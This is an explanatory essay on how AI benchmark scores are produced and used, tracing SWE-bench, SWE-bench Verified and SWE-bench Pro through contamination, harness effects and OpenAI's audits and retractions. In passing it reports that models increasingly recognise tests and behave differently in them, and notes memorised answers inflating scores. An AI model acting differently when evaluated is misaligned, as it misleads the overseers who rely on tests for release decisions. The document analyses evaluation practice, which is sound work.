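# How AI benchmarks serve as research measures, release gates and claims about intelligence

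## What a benchmark score is and the three uses made of it

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, traces the word to land surveying. Surveyors cut a horizontal groove into a surface to support a level "bench" for their rod, and measured elevations from that mark. AI researchers kept the idea of a common reference point. Every system gets the same tasks under the same conditions, so a difference between two scores should come from a difference between the two systems. The practice goes back to shared research tasks of the 1980s. Today's benchmarks include multiple-choice questions, software engineering problems and tasks in simulated offices (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

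A benchmark is a standardised capability evaluation, and a capability evaluation is any test of what a model can do. Other evaluations, for example, measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or check whether an attacker can get around its safeguards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, distinguishes these kinds in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), its guide for outside evaluators. Everyday usage is looser, and groups that want to know different things both talk about "capability evaluations". Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), who surveyed more than 125 papers for *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, point out that developers and regulators want to know whether a system is safe to deploy, while a company thinking of adopting one wants to know whether it can take over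 a task.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) observes that the same benchmark score appears in press releases, regulatory filings and public rankings. A score has three main uses. As a research measure, it helps researchers compare methods or track progress. As a release gate, it helps determine whether a developer may release a model, or with which safeguards. As an intelligence claim, it serves as evidence that a system has, lacks or approaches general intelligence. In each case, what readers can conclude from the score depends on how it was produced.

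### From 500 tasks to one number

A hypothetical test has 500 tasks. In each, a model gets a piece of software with one security flaw and must write an input that triggers the flaw. This skill is equally useful to people who maintain software and people who break into it.

The test's makers influence the score before any model runs. They choose the programming languages, the difficulty of the flaws, and whether to copy flaws from public records or plant new ones. If they doubled the share of easy flaws, most scores would rise, and the order of the models might change too. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a "benchmark lottery" hypothesis, which holds that small changes in the choice of tasks can reorder the competing methods. The tasks might also mostly measure skill at spotting one common type of flaw. That would be a problem of construct validity, the degree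 to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

A language model on its own only turns input into output. To take this test, it needs a harness ("scaffold" in some sources), the software that runs the model on the tasks. The harness controls what the model sees, which tools it can call, how much of its earlier work stays in view, what happens after an error and when the run stops. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts each of these as a choice that affects the score. In one of its examples, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a software-repair benchmark under a standard harness and 55.4% under Anthropic's own coding product. Some of the variation comes from how the harness is connected to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison in which one harness scored 73.4% when fully connected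 but only 19.1% with minimal connecting software.

It is unsettled how much harnesses matter compared with models. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. Results from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam suggest the opposite. Scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed. But most of those figures come from single runs, and *What Does a Harness Buy?* objects that nobody repeated them to measure how much scores vary by chance.

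Evaluators also differ in how much effort they put into elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance out of it. They may reword a prompt that the model misread or refused, or pay for more computing. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. The International Network warns that too little elicitation hides abilities that the model has, while elicitation tailored too closely to the test overstates them.

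A score also depends on the number of attempts allowed. Models give different answers on different runs, so each task has its own success rate. Suppose a model always solves 340 of the 500 tasks, never solves 40, and solves the remaining 120 half of the time. With one attempt per task, it averages 400 successes, or 80%. If the evaluator allows five attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them works, the expected score rises to 91%, because on each of the 120 uncertain tasks the model has only a 1 in 32 chance of failing all five attempts. If all five attempts must work, the expected score drops to 69%. Engineers call these rules pass@5 and pass^5. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends the first kind for tools where one success is enough and the second for products that must work every time.

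The scoring rule turns each attempt into a pass or a fail. For the invented test, a short program can run the model's input and check whether it triggers the flaw. Rules like this are inexpensive to run and repeatable, but they are sometimes wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing because it found a loophole in the policy and came up with a better solution for the customer than the test expected.

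A benchmark also needs a rule for scoring tasks that never ran. OpenAI once evaluated two models on only 477 of a benchmark's 500 problems because of infrastructure trouble, according to *why benchmarking is hard*, a post by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks. If 23 of the 500 invented tasks crashed, 400 successes would give a score of 80% with the crashed tasks counted as failures, or 84% with them excluded.

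The last step is to average the results, and the average can estimate two different things. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes them in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* as benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of questions like them. The two estimates may be the same, but their uncertainty differs. For the model above, chance on the 120 uncertain tasks moves the score by about 2 points either way from run to run (this and the next figure are 95% margins). If the 500 tasks are treated as a sample of all flaws of the same kind, the choice of tasks adds to the uncertainty. The standard error is then √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points, and the margin grows to about 3.5 points either way. The uncertainty is larger on smaller tests. Epoch AI tried various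 prompts and settings for one model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, and got averages from 74% to 80%, but could not distinguish the differences from chance.

### Contamination and saturation

An evaluator can take all these steps with care and still end up with a misleading number. Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. It lets a model score by memorisation, as Branford and Kraft (2026) explain in *The Benchmark Trap*, a critique of the power that benchmarks confer. Suppose that half of the invented tasks came from published reports of flaws, and that the training data included those reports. The model solves 240 of these 250 tasks and 160 of the 250 fresh ones. The average is still 80%, but it now covers two very different rates, 96% and 64%. (The published flaws might also have been easier. A gap like this raises a suspicion of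 memorisation without proving it.)

A benchmark is saturated when its top scores are too close to the ceiling to tell systems apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation by two conditions: the leading models are statistically indistinguishable, and they score near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls it stagnation, which a better generation of models may end.

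To measure how tightly the leading models cluster, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap. They then use this ratio, R, to compute an index, exp(−R²), that runs from 0 to 1. They also replace the number of tasks with its square root so that very large tests do not dominate the comparison. If the five best models on the invented test scored between 96% and 98%, R would be about 0.39 and the index about 0.86, which they class as high. Of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, 29 showed saturation. Using the square root is a judgement call. Other settings left the ranking of the benchmarks much the same but moved most of them into a different class, usually a neighbouring one. Saturation is not always bad, since on a valid test it can mean that models have solved the task.

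### Who relies on the score

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists six groups involved in AI evaluation. Model providers adjust their training in response to scores. Evaluators design tests, publish results and retire stale tests, and some take money from the providers they evaluate. Consumers, from individuals to large organisations, use scores to judge abilities they cannot check themselves. Regulators also cannot observe a provider's capabilities directly, so they act on public results and incident reports, and they can order tests. Funders direct capital towards high scorers. The media choose which results to publicise.

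Dave and colleagues made the list for a computer simulation, and it lumps some people together. Branford and Kraft separate engineers who look for errors in a model under development from researchers who want to know what models can do in general. They also include the people who write and label the test items, often for low and unstable pay. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* adds procurement specialists and technical integrators. Burden and colleagues find three motives: to compare systems, to understand why they behave as they do, and to gain assurance that they will behave acceptably.

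### Three conclusions from 80%

Now give the sentence "the model solved 80%" to three readers.

A researcher's new training method produces a model that scores 80% on the 500 tasks, and the old method's model scored 74% on the same tasks in the same harness. She concludes that the new method is better. A 6-point lead is somewhat more than luck would usually produce on a test of this size. She hardly cares whether 80% is impressive. She most fears a wrong ranking, because she and others would then build on the worse method. A harness that happens to suit one model can be enough to cause a wrong ranking. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agree on the order of the same models, and found 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, where a higher value means closer agreement. The lower figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero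 to 0.58.

The developer's safety team uses the score as a release gate. It checks whether the model has reached a threshold, the level of capability at which a developer's policy or a law requires a response. Several leading developers tie deployment to their own thresholds, and the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities". Suppose the policy requires extra safeguards at 85% on this test. With one attempt the model scores 80%, which would allow release without them, but with five attempts it reaches 91%, and an intruder would keep trying after a failure. So the team asks what the model could do for a patient and well-equipped attacker. It worries most about missing a danger, though a false alarm can also cause delay or needless restrictions.

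Burden and colleagues stress that failing to find a flaw in a system does not show that it is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. It also says that highly consequential decisions about releases rest partly on such evaluations.

The third reader wants to know how intelligent the model is. He may be a journalist, an investor or a philosopher, and he may well be a sceptic, since a poor score can count as evidence that a system lacks general intelligence. He wants to judge from the score how the model would do on tasks nobody has given it yet, and he worries about mistaking preparation for ability. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* sets two conditions for reading a strong score as a sign of wider ability: the model must not have trained on the benchmark's data, and it must have learned the concepts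 that the benchmark is meant to test. The model scored 96% on published flaws, but it may have trained on them. Its 64% on fresh flaws looks like better evidence, but if the developer drilled it on ten thousand practice flaws of the same type, it may not have learned the concepts, even if no test tasks leaked.

Test makers sometimes encourage a broad reading of their scores. Branford and Kraft single out "Humanity's Last Exam", which presents a set of very hard questions and states that high accuracy would demonstrate "expert-level performance". The full sentence limits this claim to closed-ended questions with checkable answers, but a headline can easily omit that limit.

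A benchmark's defects affect the three readers differently. If both of the researcher's models trained on the published reports behind 250 of the tasks, the two may still rank in the same order. The safety team cannot dismiss the 96% as memorisation, because a model can still use a memorised flaw to attack an unpatched machine. For the person judging intelligence, those 250 tasks, half of the test, may be worthless. Saturation affects the researcher most, because she can no longer rank the leading models, while a score of 98% is a clear warning to the safety team.

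Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish three ways people read an agent score, as a property of the model, as a sign of the field's progress and as a property of the product a company deploys. They think only the last reading is well defined, because companies deploy a model and a harness together. Others may disagree about which reading is sound, but each one needs assumptions and evidence beyond the score, which testing specialists call a validity argument. It is an open question whether one score from one run of one test can support all three readings.

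The researcher, the safety team and the sceptic may all accept the same 500 tasks and the same 80% score while disagreeing about how capable the model is, how dangerous it is and what intelligence means. Sharing a test may help them settle some of those disagreements, but it may also let each of them keep their existing view and cite the same score in support of it.

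## How one coding test, SWE-bench, came to fill all three roles

SWE-bench, a real test, has been used in much the same way as the invented one. It began in 2023 as an academic benchmark ("SWE" stands for software engineering). In 2024 OpenAI rebuilt it to help rate the dangers of its own models, and companies were soon quoting scores on it when they launched new models. The rebuilt version has 500 tasks, and by early 2026 the best models scored about 80% on it.

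### A benchmark made from old bug reports

Programmers use the website GitHub to store and discuss code. Users report a bug or request a feature by filing an "issue". Someone then offers a "pull request", a proposed change to the code, which often includes new tests. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from these records. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected the ones that had resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only the tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

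The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the human fix, and it must write a change to the code without seeing the tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check that the problem is gone. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed both before and after, so they check that nothing else has broken. A typical task has about 50 pass-to-pass tests. The model's change must pass every test of both kinds. In one task, from the documentation tool Sphinx, a model edited the right function but wrote the change as if a certain setting were always on. A test that ran with the setting off exposed the mistake.

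In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved only 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45. Some of the failures were due to the harness, which used a keyword search to choose the files the models saw. Under one setting, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the files that the human programmer had changed, its score rose to 4.8%.

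SWE-bench was meant as a research measure. The SWE-bench paper introduced 19,000 practice tasks from 37 other projects for training open models. It also offered SWE-bench Lite, 300 of the more self-contained tasks, for groups that found the full set too expensive or too discouraging. It warned that passing the tests does not make code reliable, since models often wrote code that was less thorough or harder to read than a person's. But its abstract had a broader ambition, describing progress on the benchmark as a step towards models that are "more practical, intelligent, and autonomous".

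### Why OpenAI rebuilt it

OpenAI became interested in SWE-bench because of its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Under this policy, OpenAI rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in several categories, including Model Autonomy, which covered the risk that a model might gather resources, copy itself or improve itself without human help. A model could reach Medium in that category by carrying out well-specified coding tasks on a small or specially prepared codebase.

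OpenAI allowed itself to deploy any model that rated Medium or below once its safeguards were in place, so a rating had to reach High to block a release. A coding score that pointed to Medium was more like a warning that the model was one level below that threshold.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) argued that SWE-bench was "systematically underestimating" what models could do, because some tasks were nearly impossible for reasons unrelated to programming skill. This is a problem for a release gate, since developers who rely on scores that are too low could be late to notice a risky capability.

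One of these came from scikit-learn, a library for machine learning. A user reported that a function accepted an option called "copy" but ignored it, and asked whether he was missing something. A programmer could reasonably make the option work, or conclude that the behaviour was intended. The maintainers instead left the option without effect and added a warning that it was unused, had been deprecated in version 0.22 and would be removed in version 0.24. The hidden test checks the exact wording of this warning, which the maintainers chose in a pull request discussion that the model never sees. So a model could make the option work and fail, or even guess that the maintainers wanted a warning and still fail because it worded the warning differently.

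To find such tasks, OpenAI recruited 93 software developers with experience in Python to examine 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the original set. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a good solution. OpenAI dropped the task if any of them gave a 2 or a 3 or reported another serious problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Altogether, OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks.

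That figure overstates how much of SWE-bench was broken. If each developer independently rejected one sound task in ten by mistake, the rule would throw away 27% of the sound tasks. OpenAI accepted this loss so that it could trust the tasks it kept. About 540 tasks remained, and the company chose 500 of them, including as many of the time-consuming ones as it could. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take a programmer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour.

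OpenAI's model GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, SWE-bench Verified, with the best openly available harness, compared with 16% on the original. Part of the gain could have come from an easier mix of tasks, so OpenAI also compared scores among tasks of similar difficulty. Those scores rose too, most clearly among the easier tasks, as one would expect if the developers had removed impossible tasks from every level of difficulty. However, OpenAI ran each harness only once.

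OpenAI also looked at how much the harness could change a score. On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4's score ranged from 2.7% (8 tasks solved) with an early harness that simply retrieved files to 28.3% (85 tasks) with a later one, CodeR. A safety team that had tested GPT-4 only with the early harness would have thought it almost useless at this work. OpenAI concluded that it had to keep testing models after training them, because outsiders might build better harnesses for them.

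The project gave researchers a fairer test, the developers' ratings of every task they had examined, and new software that ran each task in its own sealed environment, so that a valid solution was less likely to fail because of a badly configured machine. OpenAI had worked with SWE-bench's creators on the new version, and announced that Verified replaced both the original and Lite.

### The level disappears and the test stays

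At first OpenAI used the test as it had intended when it rebuilt it. In the system card for its model o1 (the safety report that accompanies a release), OpenAI reported a score of about 41% alongside its other tests of autonomy. In January 2025 it released a smaller model, o3-mini. According to the *o3-mini system card*, this was the first model to reach Medium on Model Autonomy, because it was better at coding and research engineering. The rules still permitted release at that level.

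OpenAI also used the test to promote o3-mini in its launch announcement, calling it the company's best released model on SWE-bench Verified. It gave two scores, 39% with an openly available harness and 61% with the company's internal tools. OpenAI referred readers to the system card for details, and the same card contained the risk rating.

Less than three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the Low and Medium levels, saying that they "were not operationally involved" in the company's work, and kept only High and Critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented this as a way to tie each remaining level to specific commitments. OpenAI also split up Model Autonomy, so that AI Self-improvement became a category it tracks closely, while long-range autonomy and self-replication became subjects for further research.

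The new High level for self-improvement requires much more than fixing bugs in Python libraries. A model reaches it when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the first under the new rules, rated both models below High in every tracked category.

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* described the removal of the lower levels as a shift of attention to the most severe risks. A critic writing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* regretted the removal, because a published Medium level had let outsiders ask how dangerous Medium was. The complaint is fair, but if OpenAI's explanation is accurate, Medium had not been changing the company's decisions anyway, and the gate that SWE-bench Verified served had been rather weak from the start.

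The level lasted eight months after the rebuild, but the test stayed in use after that. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it still described tracking this kind of coding ability as an important part of its Framework. Olivia Watkins, who works on OpenAI's evaluations, said in the Latent Space podcast interview *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* that the company had created the test for its work on model autonomy and now needed to find out whether models could automate research itself.

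### From bug fixes to "the best coding model"

By then the score was also being cited in the news. When OpenAI announced its model o3 in December 2024, the news report *OpenAI announces new o3 model* (2024) gave o3's gain of 22.8 percentage points over o1 on SWE-bench Verified as a sign that it "blows away the competition". This came just after a passage on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and on how o3 might do on a harder version of ARC-AGI, a puzzle test, so a reader could easily take the coding result as further evidence about AGI.

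More often, the claim was that a company had the best coding model. The host of the Latent Space podcast joked that the labs must share a group chat where they take turns raising the record by 0.1 points. On a 500-task test, 0.1 points is half a task, and the margin of error is dozens of times larger.

Calling a model the best at coding is a much weaker claim than calling it generally intelligent, and someone can accept the first while rejecting the second entirely. But both claims generalize from a fixed set of tasks to tasks that nobody has tried. That is a big leap from SWE-bench Verified, which covers only Python projects and in which about 90% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president who helped create it, said the tests don't capture other things people want from a coding agent, such as whether the code is clean, whether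 others can maintain it, and whether it solves the problem the way their team would. She thought the test had become popular because it was easy to use. A computer can run it quickly without anyone reading the code, and the result is a number that companies can compare.

### The audit of February 2026

Between the summer of 2025 and early 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

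Most of the faults were like the scikit-learn one. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required some detail that the issue did not mention. The tests for a task from the code checker pylint import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never gives, so a solution that uses any other name crashes. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the task did not describe. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three separate issues, but the task described only one of them, so models that fixed it correctly still failed the tests for the other two. All these tasks had got past the three reviewers in 2024. Watkins said that a bad test is much easier to spot next to a strong model's best attempt.

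The 59.4% is a share of the 138 hard tasks that OpenAI audited. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The audit did not cover the other 362, which o3 solved reliably. If no model could pass those 82 tasks fairly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the leading models were almost there. According to Latent Space, the original SWE-bench team put the ceiling higher, between 87% and 95%, which would leave only 25 to 65 impossible tasks. The two estimates may not conflict, since OpenAI also counted tasks that were extremely difficult but not impossible.

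OpenAI also found that some models passed tests they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a parameter, "edit_only", that the issue did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, which the model had evidently learned in training.

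To see how far this went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from three companies about each task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to draw out details that could only have come from training. All three models reproduced some of the answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, gave details of the issue and the fix, down to the line numbers. Because GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked, OpenAI ran a separate check for cases in which it had given too much away. The results show that each model had been trained on some of the tasks, but not how much this added to its score.

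GPT-5.2's 31 unlikely successes are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task test, which gives a rough idea of how much memory could have raised its score. The whole industry had gained about as much in the preceding six months. Memory could therefore account for the gain, but earlier models may have passed some of the same tasks from memory too, so nobody could tell whether it did.

Jimenez and colleagues had checked for this kind of problem in 2023 by comparing scores on older and newer issues. They found little difference for most models and took that as a good sign. At the time, models solved so few tasks that memorization would have been hard to detect. OpenAI itself had warned in 2024 that training data drawn from the internet probably included the tasks.

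The two defects also made each other worse. When a test accepts only one name for a function, a model that remembers the original solution passes, while one that works out its own fails. Among the highest-scoring models, the benchmark was increasingly measuring how well a model could guess what to call a function, as Glaese put it. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, even though Latent Space noted that OpenAI's models were well behind the leader on that test, which suggests that OpenAI wasn't dropping the old benchmark just because it was falling behind.

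### SWE-bench Pro and the retraction

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* with the weaknesses of Verified in mind. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. The benchmark's 1,865 tasks come from 41 codebases in several programming languages. The team left out trivial edits, and the average human solution changes 107 lines in 4 files. In Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks require changing only one or two lines.

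To limit contamination, SWE-bench Pro uses public code under licences that make companies wary of training on it, along with private code bought from start-ups. It makes 731 of its tasks public and withholds the rest, partly to check later whether models have become too well adapted to the public ones. To prevent unfair tests, it had people add a list of requirements to each task, including the names of any functions that the tests would look up. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions, compared with 8.4% when given only the bare description.

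OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that the best result on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That overstates the gain, because 23.3% matches the score that Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-5 at a medium reasoning setting with a $2 spending limit. At a high setting, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under the same limit but 41.8% in the paper's main results, where the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 43.6%. Measured from 43.6%, the gain is about 37 points instead of 57. The rise was still very fast, and it made OpenAI suspicious enough to audit the replacement as well.

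An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways. In the first, AI agents investigated each task inside its own codebase and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it.

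Many of the faults were familiar. Some tests were too strict, and some descriptions left out what the tests required, despite the added requirements. Some descriptions were actively misleading. The engineers also found many tests that were too lenient and let an incomplete fix pass. They named this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Strict tests make a model look worse than it is and lenient ones make it look better, so it is hard to say whether the total was too high or too low.

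The leading model, however, clearly passed some broken tasks. Its score of 80.3% means it passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If 249 were broken, only 482 were sound, so at least 105 of its passes were on broken tasks. On the lower count of broken tasks, the figure is at least 56. Some of these passes may have been good solutions, since a complete fix also passes a lenient test, but the score doesn't distinguish them from lucky guesses, half-finished work and memorized answers.

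OpenAI began its retraction by saying that such results feed into its deployment decisions, and that flaws in them can misrepresent safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) and distort research priorities. One set of bad tasks can do all of this because the same tasks serve every purpose. A test that is too strict may lead a safety team to underrate a model, a researcher to spend months on a weakness the model does not have, and a sceptic to cite failures that no programmer could have avoided. Leaked answers and lenient tests mislead the same people into overrating the model.

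The benefits had spread in the same way. OpenAI hired 93 developers to improve SWE-bench in 2024 because it was afraid of underestimating a danger, and the better test also helped everyone who used it to compare models or advertise one.

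## The case for benchmarks as research measures

OpenAI gave up on two coding benchmarks within five months, yet researchers keep building new ones. The best reason to do so is that benchmarks have let people who disagreed about nearly everything else find out whose method worked better, often before anyone could explain why.

To make a benchmark, someone collects examples of a task along with the right answers, publishes most of them for training and holds the rest back as a test. Researchers can do what they like with the training examples, and the test then ranks their models. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' summary of a book by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, calls this "one simple trick". The linguist Mark Liberman named it the Common Task Framework. The statistician David Donoho, quoted in the course note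 *Pre-read*, thought it was the idea from machine learning most neglected in the teaching of statistics.

In the early 1960s, several American laboratories had methods for reading handwriting but no shared test, and only each method's inventors had evaluated it. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. One method with a reported accuracy of 78.4% scored 19.6% on these cards, according to *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a critical history of benchmarking. Highleyman offered to mail the data to anyone who paid for copying and postage. Bledsoe, one of the method's inventors, later trained it on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on characters from the other ten, which was probably the first documented use of a held-out test.

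None of this required a theory of reading, and researchers didn't need a theory of vision in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a photograph. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) add in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that researchers adopted several later refinements of such networks because they raised ImageNet scores. The method has also worked outside AI. Biologists have run a shared test of protein structure prediction since 1994, and John Jumper and Demis Hassabis won a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024 for models that did far better on it than any before.

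A benchmark ranking shows which method won but not why, so it gives little guidance about what will happen under new conditions. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* points out that researchers often have to revise their conclusions about the best method when they change the experimental settings. In a conference talk, *The emerging science of benchmarks*, Hardt (2024) conceded that the field had done much with benchmarks since the 1980s but knew little about them.

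### How DARPA came to fund research by test score

Benchmarks became standard because of a funding problem. In the 1960s DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, gave AI laboratories millions of dollars and asked for little accounting in return. Researchers promised a great deal. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose work DARPA supported, assigned students to build a large part of an artificial visual system in a single summer. By the 1970s funders had lost patience. John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive, complained that researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers".

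When funding returned in 1986 under the DARPA manager Charles Wayne, each project now had a precisely defined task and a numerical measure of success, and NIST, the standards agency, ran the tests as a neutral party. Documentation from the Linguistic Data Consortium covers five rounds of speech recognition tests between March 1987 and October 1989. Sceptics said that nobody could turn water into gasoline, whatever they measured, and researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade. But Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, believe that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

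The tests worked because they met the needs of both officials and researchers. Officials who could not judge a laboratory's algorithms could see whether its error rate had fallen since the last test. Researchers could check their own progress, and some were soon testing their systems every hour on data they had set aside. Small gains added up. A few laboratories joined the tests without DARPA funding.

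So benchmark scores guided decisions from the start, rather than beginning as pure research measures that other people later put to practical use. Orr and Kang object that DARPA's method replaced people's judgment with numbers in funding decisions. That worry is reasonable, but DARPA's test suited its decision unusually well. DARPA wanted to know whether the work it paid for had advanced, and repeating a test on the same task comes close to measuring that.

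The Netflix Prize was a worse match. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system did. It kept one test set private so that contestants could not tailor their models to it. The winners reached the target in 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms. Netflix never used the combination because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort, and the company had meanwhile moved into streaming, where it could record what people watched instead of asking them for ratings. The contest may well have picked the most accurate model, but Netflix still had to decide whether that model was worth running.

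### What a held-out test can estimate

Researchers rarely care about the particular tasks in a test. They want to know how a model would do on others like them, and statistics provides the link. Suppose that a test has *n* tasks, that *xᵢ* is a task and *yᵢ* its right answer, and that ℓ is a rule that scores the model's mistake. The model *f* then has an empirical error, which is its average over the test:

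R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Its expected error is the average over the whole population of tasks from which the test came:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

With pass-or-fail scoring, the loss ℓ is 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure, so a score of 80% means an empirical error of 0.2.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which a model's test score is a good estimate of its expected score on the population of tasks. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The tasks must be independent draws from a single population, and there must be enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough, though the test may then need to be larger.

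The number of tasks a benchmark needs depends on the size of the difference a researcher wants to detect. A score of 80% on 500 tasks, as on the invented test, has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If two models with scores near 80% took separate tests of 500 tasks each, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 2.5 points. A gap of 5 points would be fairly convincing, but a gap of 2 points would mean very little. Establishing a gap of 1 point would take about 12,000 tasks per model.

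A shared test can measure the gap between two models more precisely, because both attempt the same easy and hard tasks and only the tasks on which they differ matter. If the first model alone solves *b* tasks and the second alone solves *c*, the standard error of the gap is roughly √(b + c)/n, where *n* is the total number of tasks. For example, if the first model solves 400 of 500 tasks and the second solves 385, the gap is 3 points. If *b* is 20 and *c* is 5, the standard error is 1 point and the lead is very unlikely to be luck. If *b* is 70 and *c* is 55, the standard error is 2.2 points and the lead could easily be luck.

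Readers can't tell from a published average which of these cases applies. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) criticizes evaluators for routinely discarding the results for individual tasks once they have computed the total. It argues that they should publish these results, and offers a repository of 10.7 million responses from 444 models to show that this is practical.

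In practice, researchers strain the independence condition most. They try a change, keep it if the test score goes up, and repeat. Suppose someone makes 100 versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 80%, and their results on the 500 tasks are independent of each other. The best version will typically score between 84% and 85%, although it is no better than the rest. Real versions resemble each other, so the effect is usually smaller, but a field can repeat this process on the same test for years.

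### Rebuilding ImageNet

Researchers used ImageNet this way. In its annual challenge, models sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, and the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. The test set had roughly 100 images per class, so chance was not a serious concern, but researchers might have spent those years fitting their models to the quirks of one collection of photographs.

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as possible, and ran the well-known models on it. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that the models did about 11% to 14% worse but kept their ranking. The drop was smaller for the newer and more accurate models. Researchers had been peeking at the old test for longest when they built those models, so if peeking had caused the drop, it should not have shrunk. Recht's team concluded that the new photographs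 differed from the old ones in some subtle way.

Rankings also carried over to other datasets. Simon Kornblith and colleagues applied 16 ImageNet models to other image classification tasks and found that they ranked in nearly the same order. Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt took six learning algorithms that had successively raised ImageNet scores, trained them on an alternative dataset called ImageNot, and got similar gains.

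The best reply to critics who call benchmarks arbitrary is that an arbitrary set of images did not mislead researchers if a different set would have produced the same winners. The critics do have some evidence. Orr and Kang cite a finding that more than 70% of the datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from another field, and ImageNet has 90 classes for dog breeds. Highleyman acknowledged that his own characters were an incomplete and temporary standard.

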